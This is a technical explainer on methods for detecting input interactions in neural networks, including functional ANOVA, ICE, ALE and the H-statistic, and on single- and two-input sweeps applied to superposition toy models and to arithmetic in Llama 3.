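**Functional analysis of variance**, or functional ANOVA, extends the table to any number of inputs. It writes the output as a constant, plus a function of each input, plus a function of each pair, and so on. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the version for independent inputs to Hoeffding in 1948. **Sobol indices** are each function's share of the output's variance. They lie between 0 and 1 and, for independent inputs, sum to 1. An index measures the size of an effect, but not its sign, shape or location. For instance, the shares in the example would be the same if the slope of yA fell from 1.5 to 1 as b rose, instead of rising from 1 to 1.5.

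With 100 inputs, the full decomposition has 2^100 components, so in practice analysts stop at pairs, which leaves 5,051. Ferrere and colleagues found that single inputs and pairs often captured most of the variance in models of tabular data. The remaining variance could come partly from the three-input units that pairwise grids also miss.

Friedman (2001) introduced **partial dependence** in *Greedy function approximation*. On the worked grid, its average curve consists of the column means, 0, 0.583 and 1.25. Averaging can hide an input's entire effect as well as its interactions. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the slope of one input was −5 when a second input was negative and 5 otherwise. They trained a boosted-tree model on this data, and the partial dependence plot for the first input was almost flat.

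**Individual conditional expectation curves** (ICE) skip the averaging, and in the same example they showed one group of lines rising and another falling. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve and the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the swept input. If the model is additive, the standard deviation is zero everywhere. For yA with b spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.5 · √(a(1 − a)), which peaks at 0.25 when a = 0.5, where half the curves have passed their kink. In a model of Boston house prices, the slopes for the age of homes were near zero up to about 60, then positive for some districts and negative for others. The curves alone don't show which held input causes the slopes to differ, so Goldstein and colleagues colour them by a second input. *VINE* (2019) mentions that with large datasets the lines cover each other up.

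**Accumulated local effects** (ALE) have a version for pairs of inputs. It resembles the square-by-square contrasts above, but each square uses only the training examples that fall in it. For each example, the method moves the two swept inputs to the four corners of the square, keeps the other inputs fixed, and takes the contrast. It averages the contrasts within each square, adds these averages up across the grid, and removes the effects of the single inputs. The averaging hides variation among examples in the same square. With 50 values per input, a partial dependence surface for a pair takes 625 times as many runs as ALE.

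An interaction surface can easily mislead because it shows only the remainder after the inputs' own effects are subtracted. Apley analysed a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. For 75-year-olds, the interaction surface fell by 0.5 as weekly working hours went from 35 to 80, but with the effect of hours added back, the model's prediction rose by about 0.6 in log-odds. Similarly, in the worked grid at b = 0, the remainder falls from 0.111 to −0.139 as a increases, while yA rises from 0 to 1.

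**The H-statistic** of Friedman and Popescu reduces an interaction to one number. For inputs j and k, with all partial dependence functions centred to average zero,

H² = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

where F_jk is the joint partial dependence on the pair, F_j and F_k are the single ones, and the sums run over the data. With only two inputs and equal weights, H² is the interaction share. It is 0.028 for yA, which makes H about 0.17, so a report needs to specify which of the two it gives.

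The denominator covers only the pair's own variation. If an output is 10c + 0.01ab, with a, b and c independent and centred on zero, H for a and b is 1, although the interaction has almost no influence on the output. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole output to measure that influence. Estimates from small samples can also be badly wrong. In *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022), H computed on 5% of the data, which was still 100,000 observations, equalled 1 for some pairs that didn't interact. There is also no agreed scale for judging whether an interaction is strong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H can exceed 1.

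### Correlated inputs

On a designed grid, the contrast, the ICE curves and the variance shares correctly describe the network at the grid points, even if the inputs were correlated in training. But like partial dependence and the H-statistic, they may rely on input combinations that training never included.

Estimating Sobol indices directly from correlated data can make a correlation between the tasks' inputs look like a cross-task effect. Suppose yB = b, and a and b are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Then a explains 81% of the variance of yB, so its index is 0.81, although a has no effect on yB. The index for b is 1, so the two indices sum to more than 1. *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013) warns that such an index mixes up the dependence between inputs with their interaction.

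ALE is more reliable because it moves each example only a short distance, but its single-input curves can still include part of an interaction. Apley gives the example of the product x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal and have correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is flat at zero, whereas the ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1). He says it is unclear which is more meaningful, because it is doubtful that x₁ has a meaningful separate effect when the inputs are correlated and interact strongly. With either method, the surface for the pair recovers the product, up to functions of the single inputs.

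A generalised form of functional ANOVA also allows correlated inputs. It weights each point by how common it is, and requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its inputs. The effects of a and b may then be correlated, so the variance no longer splits into separate shares. On a grid, Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm computes this decomposition by repeatedly subtracting weighted row averages and then weighted column averages from the interaction table, until both are zero. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each making up 45% of cases, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each making up 5%. The interaction's share of the variance in yA drops from 3.7% to 1.0%, but the contrast stays at 0.5.

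For this method, Ferrere and colleagues assume that the density of the data is above some minimum everywhere in the input box. When a whole corner is empty, that assumption fails, and the interaction there depends on how the network extrapolates. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), Hooker and Mentch reject the shortcut of averaging only the plausible stretch of each ICE curve, because different curves would then enter the average at different values of the swept input, and an effect of the held input could be mistaken for an effect of the swept one.

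Correlated inputs in the training data can also lead the network to learn an interaction that the task does not have. If inputs a and b are nearly equal, so are a² and ab, and the network may learn either. Friedman and Popescu call these interactions spurious, although the network does contain them.

### The scale of the output

Whether a and b interact can depend on the units of the output. Consider a network that classifies, with a logit (its raw score, the logarithm of the odds) of a + b. The probability is 1/(1 + e^−(a + b)). With each input at 0 or 2, the outputs are:

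| | Logit, a = 0 | Logit, a = 2 | Probability, a = 0 | Probability, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| b = 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The contrast is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 in logits and 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.28 in probabilities. Raising a adds 0.381 to the probability when b = 0 but only 0.101 when b = 2, because little room is left below 1. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls such an interaction "mechanical", because the curve that turns logits into probabilities produces it even when the underlying score has no interaction. Conversely, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 are additive, but their logits have a contrast of −0.5.

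If raising a increases the output at one value of b and decreases it at another, no increasing transformation of the output can remove the interaction. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that an interaction can be transformed away if its lines don't cross. The example network shows that the lines must not touch either. With a at 0.5 and 1 and b at 0 and 1, taking logarithms of yA removes the interaction, because changing b from 0 to 1 multiplies the output by 1.5 at both values of a. But once the grid includes a = 0, where b makes no difference, no strictly increasing transformation can remove it, because b still makes a difference at a = 1.

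Logits are usually the better scale for studying how the network combines its inputs, because the last layer forms them by adding up contributions. Probabilities are better for judging the consequences. With more than two classes, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the investigator should track the difference between two logits across the sweep rather than a single logit. Complete independence doesn't raise this problem of scale, because if b never changes a task's output, it doesn't change any function of that output.

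### Seeds and a threshold for "no cross-task effect"

The network is deterministic, so repeating the sweep adds no information. The uncertainty is about what another training run would produce, so the sample size is the number of trained networks, not the nine cells in a grid.

The investigator should therefore calculate each measure separately for each network before summarising, since contrasts of 0.5 in five networks and −0.5 in five others would cancel in an averaged surface. Ten values are few enough to show individually. Apley similarly plots curves from 50 neural networks, each trained on a fresh sample, as separate grey lines around the true effect. The ALE curves all stay close to the true effect, while many of the partial dependence curves are far from it, which an average could have hidden.

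Suppose that, with a at 1, moving b from 0 to 1 changes yA by 0.02 on average across ten networks, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the changes are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0 to 0.04. The interval for the next network trained is much wider, from about −0.05 to 0.09. A reader who plans to use one network needs the second interval. Similarly, if all ten networks are within a limit, up to 26% of networks could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound below 5% takes 59 networks, all within the limit.

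Trained networks rarely have an effect of exactly zero, so "no cross-task effect" has to mean "smaller than some tolerance". To show this, the whole confidence interval for the effect has to lie inside the tolerance. Failing to find a statistically significant effect isn't enough, because a study with three noisy networks would nearly always pass. A suitable measure is the largest change in yA that b causes at any value of a on the grid, which is 0.5 for the example network. Unlike a variance share, this measure doesn't shrink when the cases where b affects yA are rare.

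The tolerance should depend on how the output is used, for instance the smallest change in yA that would alter a decision. For probabilities, a tolerance in log-odds is less awkward than a fixed tolerance in probability. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* notes that going from 0.5 to 0.55 is a shift of 0.2 in log-odds, about the same as going from 0.10 to 0.12, and that above 0.95 a rise of 0.05 is impossible.

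Noise in the data creates apparent interactions, so H isn't zero even when there are no real ones. To measure this baseline, Friedman and Popescu retrain their model on artificial data without interactions, much as Goldstein and colleagues do for their line-up of plots, and compute H each time. They subtract the average of ten such runs from the real value and compare the difference with the spread of those ten values. In a test with 100 inputs, the method picked out the five that interacted and found no evidence of interactions for the other five they displayed.

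A comparable baseline for cross-task effects is a set of networks with the same architecture that learn only task A, with b present as an irrelevant input. Any effect b has in these networks can't come from sharing units with task B. If b's effect is no larger in the multi-task networks, there is no evidence that learning the tasks together caused the interference, although an effect above the tolerance would still matter to anyone using the network.

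## Single-input sweeps of networks that compute many functions at once

A series of papers from 2025 and 2026 used single-input sweeps, with all other inputs held at zero, on a small network that seemed to compute more than its size should allow. The response curves were nearly identical in a version of the network that probably lacks the property under study and a later version that probably has it.

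### The compressed-computation model

A network performs computation in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions of its inputs than it has hidden units, by sharing the units among the functions. This relies on sparse inputs, which are zero most of the time, so that few functions need the shared units at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, a 2024 paper by Hänni and colleagues, constructed a network that does this. The construction doesn't show that ordinary training finds such networks, but the toy network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* looked like a trained example.

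That network has 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, and for each input xᵢ it has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to 1,000 internal numbers. A residual connection carries these numbers directly to the output, where the transpose of the matrix maps them back to 100 outputs. This path provides the xᵢ term, so the 50 hidden units only need to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

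The obvious solution gives one unit to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, it is negative half the time, and the error is then zero because its ReLU is zero. The other half of the time, the squared error averages 1/3. The average error is therefore 1/6 for an active input that is ignored and, since half of the inputs are ignored, 1/12 (0.0833) across all active inputs. The trained network reached about 0.06, and its weights weren't concentrated on particular inputs, which suggested that it computed all 100 functions.

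Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they weren't sure that it was computation in superposition. They suspected that their solutions depended too little on input sparsity, but couldn't settle the question.

### Two solutions with different curves

Bhagat and colleagues trained versions of the network on data with different activation probabilities (the chance that any given input is non-zero). They varied one input at a time and plotted the matching output, meaning the one with the same index. The networks learned two kinds of solution. When the activation probability was below about 5%, all 100 inputs produced similar curves, with each output reaching roughly 70% of the correct value. When it was above about 20%, half of the inputs produced accurate curves and the other half produced almost no response.

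The second kind is close to the obvious solution. Each of 50 inputs has its own unit, and the network slightly reduces the remaining error by adding an offset to the ignored outputs. A single-input sweep identifies this solution immediately, which a test score averaged over all the outputs would not do.

The even curves are harder to interpret. The hidden units in the simplified networks have no constant terms, so when only one input is active, every unit switches on or off at zero. Each response curve is therefore two straight lines that meet at zero. Two runs, at 1 and −1, determine the whole curve, so a finer grid adds no information.

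For positive xᵢ, the slope of output i can be calculated by taking each unit with a positive weight from xᵢ, multiplying that weight by the unit's weight to output i, and summing the products. Braun and colleagues had already plotted these products, which they called neuron contributions. Their weight plots and the later response curves are therefore largely the same evidence, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation.

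### The mixing matrix

The fault lay in the residual connection. If the 100 random directions in the 1,000-number space were exactly perpendicular, transposing the matrix would recover every input perfectly. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular. Each output therefore picks up a little of every other active input, typically about 1/√1000, or 3%, of its value. To produce the correct answer, the hidden units have to cancel this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target is

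ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WWᵀ.

Here W is the random matrix, with one row for each input, and I is the identity matrix. The mixing matrix M adds a little of each input to the labels of the others.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual connection and trained a plain network on these labels, which gave the same results and let them vary M freely. With M set to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution. As they scaled M up, the loss fell almost linearly, then eventually rose again. A random symmetric matrix worked nearly as well as the original one. To check whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution, they also took a network trained on mixed labels and continued training it on clean ones. The loss immediately jumped to the level of the obvious solution or higher.

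A linear example with two inputs and one hidden unit shows how extra noise in the labels can make a task easier. Suppose the clean labels are 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂, and mixing changes them to 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The unit can take either x₁ alone or the sum x₁ + x₂, and in each case the outgoing weights are chosen to fit the labels best.

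| Input to the unit | Total squared error, clean labels | Total squared error, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The two solutions perform equally well on clean labels, but the shared unit does much better on mixed labels, because mixing makes the two labels similar and one number nearly suffices for both. The large model can benefit in a similar way. Mixing makes some combinations of the inputs matter more to the labels than others, so the 50 units can represent mainly the important ones. Bhagat and colleagues report that the trained units' weights lie mostly in the space spanned by the 50 combinations with the largest eigenvalues of M.

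They also built weights directly from M by factorising it into two smaller matrices, one of them non-negative. This untrained network also beat the obvious solution, but its loss didn't match the trained network's, and its weights looked different from the trained ones. The full mechanism is still unknown. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the curves of loss against mixing come from single runs without error bars. I think the case against the original interpretation is strong anyway, because the advantage disappears both at M = 0 and when the labels are changed.

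### Reading every output

When only one input is active, the mixing appears only in the 99 outputs that don't match it. The rows of W have length 1, so every diagonal entry of M is zero, and no input is mixed into its own label. For example, when x₇ is the only active input, the hidden units' label for output 7 is exactly ReLU(x₇).

Single-input sweeps have the same limitation in the two-input example. On mixed labels, the shared solution gives 0.4(x₁ + x₂) at both outputs. Sweeping x₁ and reading output 1 produces the same curve, with a slope of 0.4, as sweeping x₂ and reading output 2. These matching curves don't reveal that output 2 also has a slope of 0.4 when x₁ is swept, which means the network doesn't distinguish between its two inputs.

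By a rough calculation, the matching outputs account for only about a quarter of the large model's loss. If each one reaches 70% of the correct value, its squared error averages 0.3²/6, or 0.015 per active input, while the total loss was about 0.06. The rest must come mainly from outputs whose own inputs were zero. Comparing only the matching outputs would give 0.015 for the network against 0.083 for the obvious solution, which greatly overstates the network's advantage.

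Every run already produces all 100 outputs, so recording the others requires no extra runs. The slopes form one 100 × 100 table for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. In a network that fits the mixing, the off-diagonal slopes should follow the entries of M. Bhagat and colleagues found this pattern in the weights by multiplying the incoming and outgoing weight matrices and comparing the product with M. Leakage that came only from the sharing of units would not be expected to follow M.

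*Interpretability in Parameter Space* includes one test with a single active input, x₄₂ = 1. It plots the hidden layer's output with half of the components of a decomposed copy of the network switched off, to see whether the component for input 42 is the one that matters. This tests the decomposition, and because it uses a single input value, it could not check for mixing across all the inputs.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

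Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that the target was ReLU(xᵢ). They also replaced the usual loss, the average squared error, with the average fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily.

For example, suppose a network has two outputs. If one is exact and the other is wrong by 1, the squared errors sum to 1. If both are wrong by 0.7, they sum to 0.98, which is only slightly lower. With fourth powers, the sums are 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error across both outputs gives a much lower total.

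The two losses led to very different networks. To measure the difference, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim calculated each input's mean squared error, then the coefficient of variation of these 100 errors, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. It is exactly 1 if half of the inputs have no error and the other half share the same error. Training on the squared error gave 0.999, which is the obvious solution again. All five higher exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave values between 0.028 and 0.046. The result varied by at most 0.003 between random seeds.

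Errors of similar size across inputs could also mean that the network handles all the inputs equally badly, so the size of the loss matters too. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, the obvious solution had 28 times the loss of the trained network. Adding the best offset to the ignored outputs only reduced this to 26 times.

They then swept each input alone and recorded its matching output. The average curve was a ReLU with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the 100 curves were so similar that the band containing the middle 90% was too narrow to see. On this plot the network looks much like the earlier one, whose outputs reached about 70% of the correct values. The new result is more convincing because the labels contain no mixing, which cannot be seen from the curves.

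Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the low slope, which they call attenuation, as a response to interference. An active input also affects the outputs of inactive inputs that share its units, and scaling down all the outputs reduces this leakage. For example, suppose that setting one input to 1 produces the correct value at its own output and a leak of 0.1 at 50 others. The leaks add 50 × 0.1⁴, or 0.005, to the loss. Multiplying all the outputs by 0.85 creates an error of 0.15 at the correct output but cuts the total loss to about 0.003.

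This explanation is plausible, but a plot of matching outputs shows only the attenuation, not the leakage that supposedly causes it. Measuring the off-diagonal slopes would test the explanation directly. If it is right, they should be largest between inputs that share the most units.

### Evidence from the weights

The main evidence for computation in superposition is therefore the loss and the weights. The incoming weights fall into two clearly separate groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. For each input, the units with large weights form what Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call a codeword. Every codeword has 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and every unit belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a single positive input is active, its codeword units switch on and the slightly negative weights keep the others off.

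The outgoing weights then identify the codeword. They are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the incoming weights. A pseudoinverse is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained outgoing weights with the scaled pseudoinverse, the loss rose by only 15%.

They also ran a swap test, in which they moved the activations produced by one input to the codeword units of another and checked which output was largest. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the second input's output was largest. This supports the claim that the choice of active units, not their exact activations, identifies the input. I don't find the test very demanding, though. The large weights vary by only about 18% around their average, so the swapped activations were already close to those the second input would have produced. The test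 also uses one active input at a time, so it doesn't show that the network can separate two overlapping codewords.

As a stricter test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a network from the description. They kept the codewords and replaced all the weights with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers: the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the pseudoinverse. The loss was 13% above the trained network's. Codewords they designed, with five units each and as little overlap as possible, gave a loss within 12% of the trained network's. Random codewords, with no limit on overlap, gave 1.9 times the trained loss. Which units serve which input seems to matter little, provided the codewords overlap as little as possible.

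The remaining gap is partly unexplained. Units that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights. Restoring the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, without the residual connection, changed almost nothing. In a network with ten times as many inputs and units, the errors were also even (coefficient of variation 0.06), but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

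### How much of the data a single-input sweep covers

In these experiments each input was active with probability 0.02, so on average two of the 100 were active at once. When a given input is active, the chance that the other 99 are all zero is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%. A single-input sweep describes the network's behaviour in those cases and leaves out the other 86.5%. The coverage depends heavily on the activation probability:

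| Activation probability | Active input is alone | One other is active | Two or more others are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.6% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 37.0% | 26.1% |
| 0.02 | 13.5% | 27.3% | 59.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

A single-input sweep comes close to describing normal use at 0.001, but at 0.02, even adding every pair of inputs would raise coverage to only about 41%.

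The missing cases would matter less if the network added up its responses to separate inputs, but the weights of the fourth-power network imply that it doesn't. Suppose inputs i and j share one unit, with a weight of 0.34 from each. With xⱼ alone at −0.5, the large negative total keeps j's codeword units off and the outputs barely move, which is correct because ReLU(−0.5) is 0. A single-input sweep therefore suggests that negative values of xⱼ are harmless. But if xⱼ is held at −0.5 while xᵢ is swept, the shared unit receives 0.34xᵢ − 0.17, so it stays off until xᵢ reaches 0.5.

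If input i has five units that contribute equally, losing one of them lowers the slope at output i from 0.81 to about 0.65 for xᵢ between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the slope returns to 0.81, but the output remains lower, reaching about 0.73 instead of 0.81 at xᵢ = 1. These figures are estimates from the average weights and ignore the small negative ones, but they still predict a cross-task effect and a kink that no single-input sweep could show.

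Such pairs should be common. An input has between five and six units on average, and each unit also serves about ten other inputs. That makes about 54 instances of sharing, spread over 99 other inputs. If two codewords rarely share more than one unit, about half of all pairs overlap.

Sweeping every pair takes fewer runs here than in general. Because the units have no constants, multiplying all the inputs by the same positive number multiplies all the outputs by that number too, so the outputs on the edge of the square in which xᵢ and xⱼ vary determine the whole response surface. On a 21 × 21 grid, the edge takes 80 runs per pair instead of 441, or 396,000 runs for all 4,950 pairs. Sweeping one input against random draws of the other 99 would cover the cases with three or more active inputs.

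### Tests at several sparsities

Changing the activation probability at test time is a quicker check than sweeping pairs of inputs. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the probability used to train it, which mixes the effect of the test data with that of the learned solution. Bhagat and colleagues tested each trained network across the whole range of probabilities. The networks with even curves did well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones, whereas the networks that served half of the inputs had a constant error per active input on sparse data and did better on dense data. The suspicion that the solution hardly depended on sparsity had come from testing each network only at its training probability.

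Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, asked how many inputs can be active before the hidden layer no longer distinguishes them reliably. They trained networks with twice as many inputs as hidden units, then treated each input as either on or off. For each input, they calculated the smallest number of active inputs at which comparing a weighted sum of the units' totals with a threshold can't always tell whether that input is on, whatever the weights and threshold. The table gives this limit for the worst input in the network, which can be read reliably only when the number of active inputs is below the limit.

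| Hidden units | Trained on squared error | Trained on fourth power | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.000 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.002 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.015 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.065 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

With 100 or more units, even the networks trained on squared error pass when only one input is active, but they fail when two are. A test with one active input would therefore not distinguish them from the fourth-power networks, which can handle several times as many active inputs.

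The untrained column shows that random weights already provide most of the capacity of the fourth-power networks, and training adds only between one and two active inputs. The limits describe the worst combination of inputs, which may be very rare, so a network can exceed its limit and still work well on typical data.

### When the correct single-input response is flat

A single-input sweep shows part of the function in the ReLU task, but for some tasks it shows none of it. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task that Hänni and colleagues had introduced. Each network took 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to compute an answer for each of the 4,950 pairs.

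When only one input is on, every correct answer is 0, so a perfect network and a network that always outputs 0 have identical single-input sweeps. In terms of the interaction contrast, no input has an effect on its own, and the whole function is interaction.

The hidden units do respond in such a sweep, but their contributions cancel. Newgas found that each unit's incoming weights take one of two values, which are typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four classes. With a constant of 0.05 and all the other inputs at zero, their activations are:

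| v₁, v₂ | A: both weights 0.1 | B₁: 0.1 and −0.25 | B₂: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: both −0.25 | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the output for the pair, where A, B₁, B₂ and C are the activations of the four classes. When v₂ is 0, A always equals B₁ and B₂ always equals C, so the output is exactly 0 for every value of v₁, including values between 0 and 1. Sweeping v₁ over a finer grid or a wider range would therefore still show no effect. When v₂ is 1, moving v₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

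In the trained network, each class contains many units, and the outgoing weights average out the noise from the other active inputs. Almost every unit contributes to every output, whereas each input in the fourth-power network has only 5 to 7 units. Newgas estimates that the variance of the noise grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of units. Again, a test with very few active inputs would overstate how well the network performs in use.

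Single-input sweeps can still detect one kind of failure in this task. When ten or more inputs were active at once in training, some networks learned to output roughly 0.4(v₁ + v₂), which isn't an AND. Turning on one input gives 0.4 instead of 0, so the sweep shows the error. A correct network must produce a flat curve, but a flat curve doesn't establish that the network is correct.

Even a sweep of all the pairs would test the network outside its training data, as would runs with a single active input, because exactly three inputs were active in every training example in Newgas's main experiments. It is practical to run every set of three instead, since there are only 161,700 ways to choose three inputs out of 100. In each of these runs, only 3 of the 4,950 correct answers are 1, so a network that always outputs 0 would be right 99.9% of the time. For this reason, Newgas gave the rare 1s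 extra weight in training, and an investigator should report results for them separately.

A correct result for every triple would show what the network computes on its training distribution, but not that the hidden layer had learned to compute it. Shi and colleagues point out that, according to Hänni and colleagues, a linear readout can approximately recover every pairwise AND from a suitable hidden layer with random weights. In some of the networks that Newgas trained with many active inputs, the incoming weights stayed near their initial values and the networks relied entirely on the outgoing ones. To find out which units contribute to the result, the investigator has to vary two inputs and record the hidden units as well as the outputs.

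## Two-input sweeps read at the hidden units

A hidden unit's response surface is easiest to read as a heatmap, with a on the horizontal axis, b on the vertical axis and colour showing the activation. Arithmetic suits this method because the inputs are whole numbers, so a grid can include every pair in a range.

The table describes five possible units in a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99, a grid of 10,000 pairs.

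| The unit is active when | Picture | Active pairs | Sweep of a with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is from 30 to 39 | One vertical stripe | 1,000 | Active from 30 to 39 |
| a + b is from 90 to 99 | One diagonal stripe | 955 | Active from 90 to 99 |
| a is from 30 to 39 and b from 50 to 59 | One isolated block | 100 | Never active |
| a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | A lattice of dots, 10 apart | 100 | Never active |
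| a + b ends in 5 | Diagonal lines, 10 apart | 1,000 | Active when a ends in 5 |

A vertical stripe means the unit depends only on a, and a horizontal stripe means it depends only on b. Diagonals that fall from left to right mean it depends on the sum a + b, which is constant along them. Diagonals that rise mean it depends on the difference. An isolated block indicates a conjunction, since a and b must both be in the right range. A repeating pattern means the dependence is periodic, which in arithmetic often comes from the last digit.

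With b held at 0, the two units that detect sums look like detectors for a, and the block and the lattice don't show up. Variance shares don't distinguish the block from the lattice, since in both, each number accounts for about 9% of the variance and the interaction for 82%.

Skipping input values to save runs can hide or distort a repeating pattern. Suppose a unit is active whenever a ends in 6. On a grid of 0, 10, 20 and so on, it is never active. On a grid of 0, 9, 18 and so on, it is active at 36, 126 and 216, so its period appears to be 90 instead of 10.

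### What a unit can compute in one step

The picture can also show that a unit relies on earlier units. When a and b enter as plain numbers, a first-layer ReLU unit is active on one side of a straight line. The shared unit in the three-unit network, for example, is active where a + b exceeds 1. A language model instead gives each number its own learned list of values. If a unit only adds up what it receives from the two numbers, its total is p(a) + q(b), where p and q can be any functions, so the picture can contain stripes, blocks and lattices.

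Suppose a unit applies ReLU to one weighted sum, p(a) + q(b), where a and b are the two input numbers. Such a unit can't produce a thin diagonal in the sweep. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive. The same four terms make up p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of those totals must be positive, and the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A unit that responds only to sums of exactly 5 must therefore take input from units that have already combined the two numbers. This argument can fail for the hidden units of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, because each one multiplies two quantities that are computed from separate weighted sums.

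### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used grids of this kind to study how language models do arithmetic, mainly in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so it has to produce the whole answer to "226 − 68 =" in one run.

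Before plotting anything, they used activation patching to find the units that affect the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a unit's activation with its value from a different prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For each of the four operators, they kept the 200 most influential units in each of 16 layers. These 3,200 units per operator, about 1.5% of the units in those layers, were enough for the model to answer correctly when the other units there stayed at their average activation.

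They then recorded each unit at the "=" sign, with both numbers running from 0 to 300. They left out prompts whose answer was negative or longer than one token. This removed half of the number pairs for subtraction and about 94% for multiplication, where most of the remaining pairs include at least one small number.

Many of the plots had recognisable patterns, from which Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of types. A unit could respond to a range of values, to a remainder (such as numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5), to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. For division, some units responded to a small set of unrelated answers. A program then compared each unit with each type. For a type that covered 1,000 prompts, for example, it took the 1,000 prompts that activated the unit most and assigned the type if at least 60% of them matched. For types based on the answer, it first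 multiplied the activation by the unit's contribution to the correct answer's logit. The program assigned at least one type to 91% of the units, and several types to many of them.

The 60% threshold is strict for some labels and lenient for others. A range of ten values for the first number covers about 3% of addition prompts, so an unrelated unit would score about 3%. But half of all prompts have an even first number, so an unrelated unit would score about 50% on the label for even numbers. The program also doesn't take the shape of the response into account. A unit whose activation rises steadily with the first number would almost perfectly match a label for first numbers from roughly 200 to 300, although it has no preferred range.

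The ablation experiments are better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the units with a given label to zero, accuracy on prompts that fit the label fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. For each prompt, they also removed units whose labels fit its numbers and answer. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of units whose labels didn't fit, so the labels predict which units a prompt depends on.

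Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Each unit responds to a simple pattern and slightly boosts the answers that go with it, and the correct answer wins because many units boost it. For 226 − 68, one unit boosts answers between 150 and 180. The units' labels don't explain the model's mistakes. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching units on average than prompts it got right, but the units' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower.

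### Adding digit by digit

A plot over whole numbers may not be the best way to view these units. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that language models compute the hundreds, tens and ones digits of an answer with separate groups of hidden units. They selected the groups with a Fisher score, which is high when a unit's activation differs a lot between digit problems, such as 7 + 1 and 7 + 2, and varies little within each.

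To test the groups, they copied activations from one sum into another. For example, 123 + 456 is 579 and 123 + 562 is 685. Copying only the units-digit group's activations from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 575. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the answer changed exactly as predicted in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In the smaller model, an average of 60% of the hidden units in a layer belonged to one of the groups, so the result is weak evidence about any single unit.

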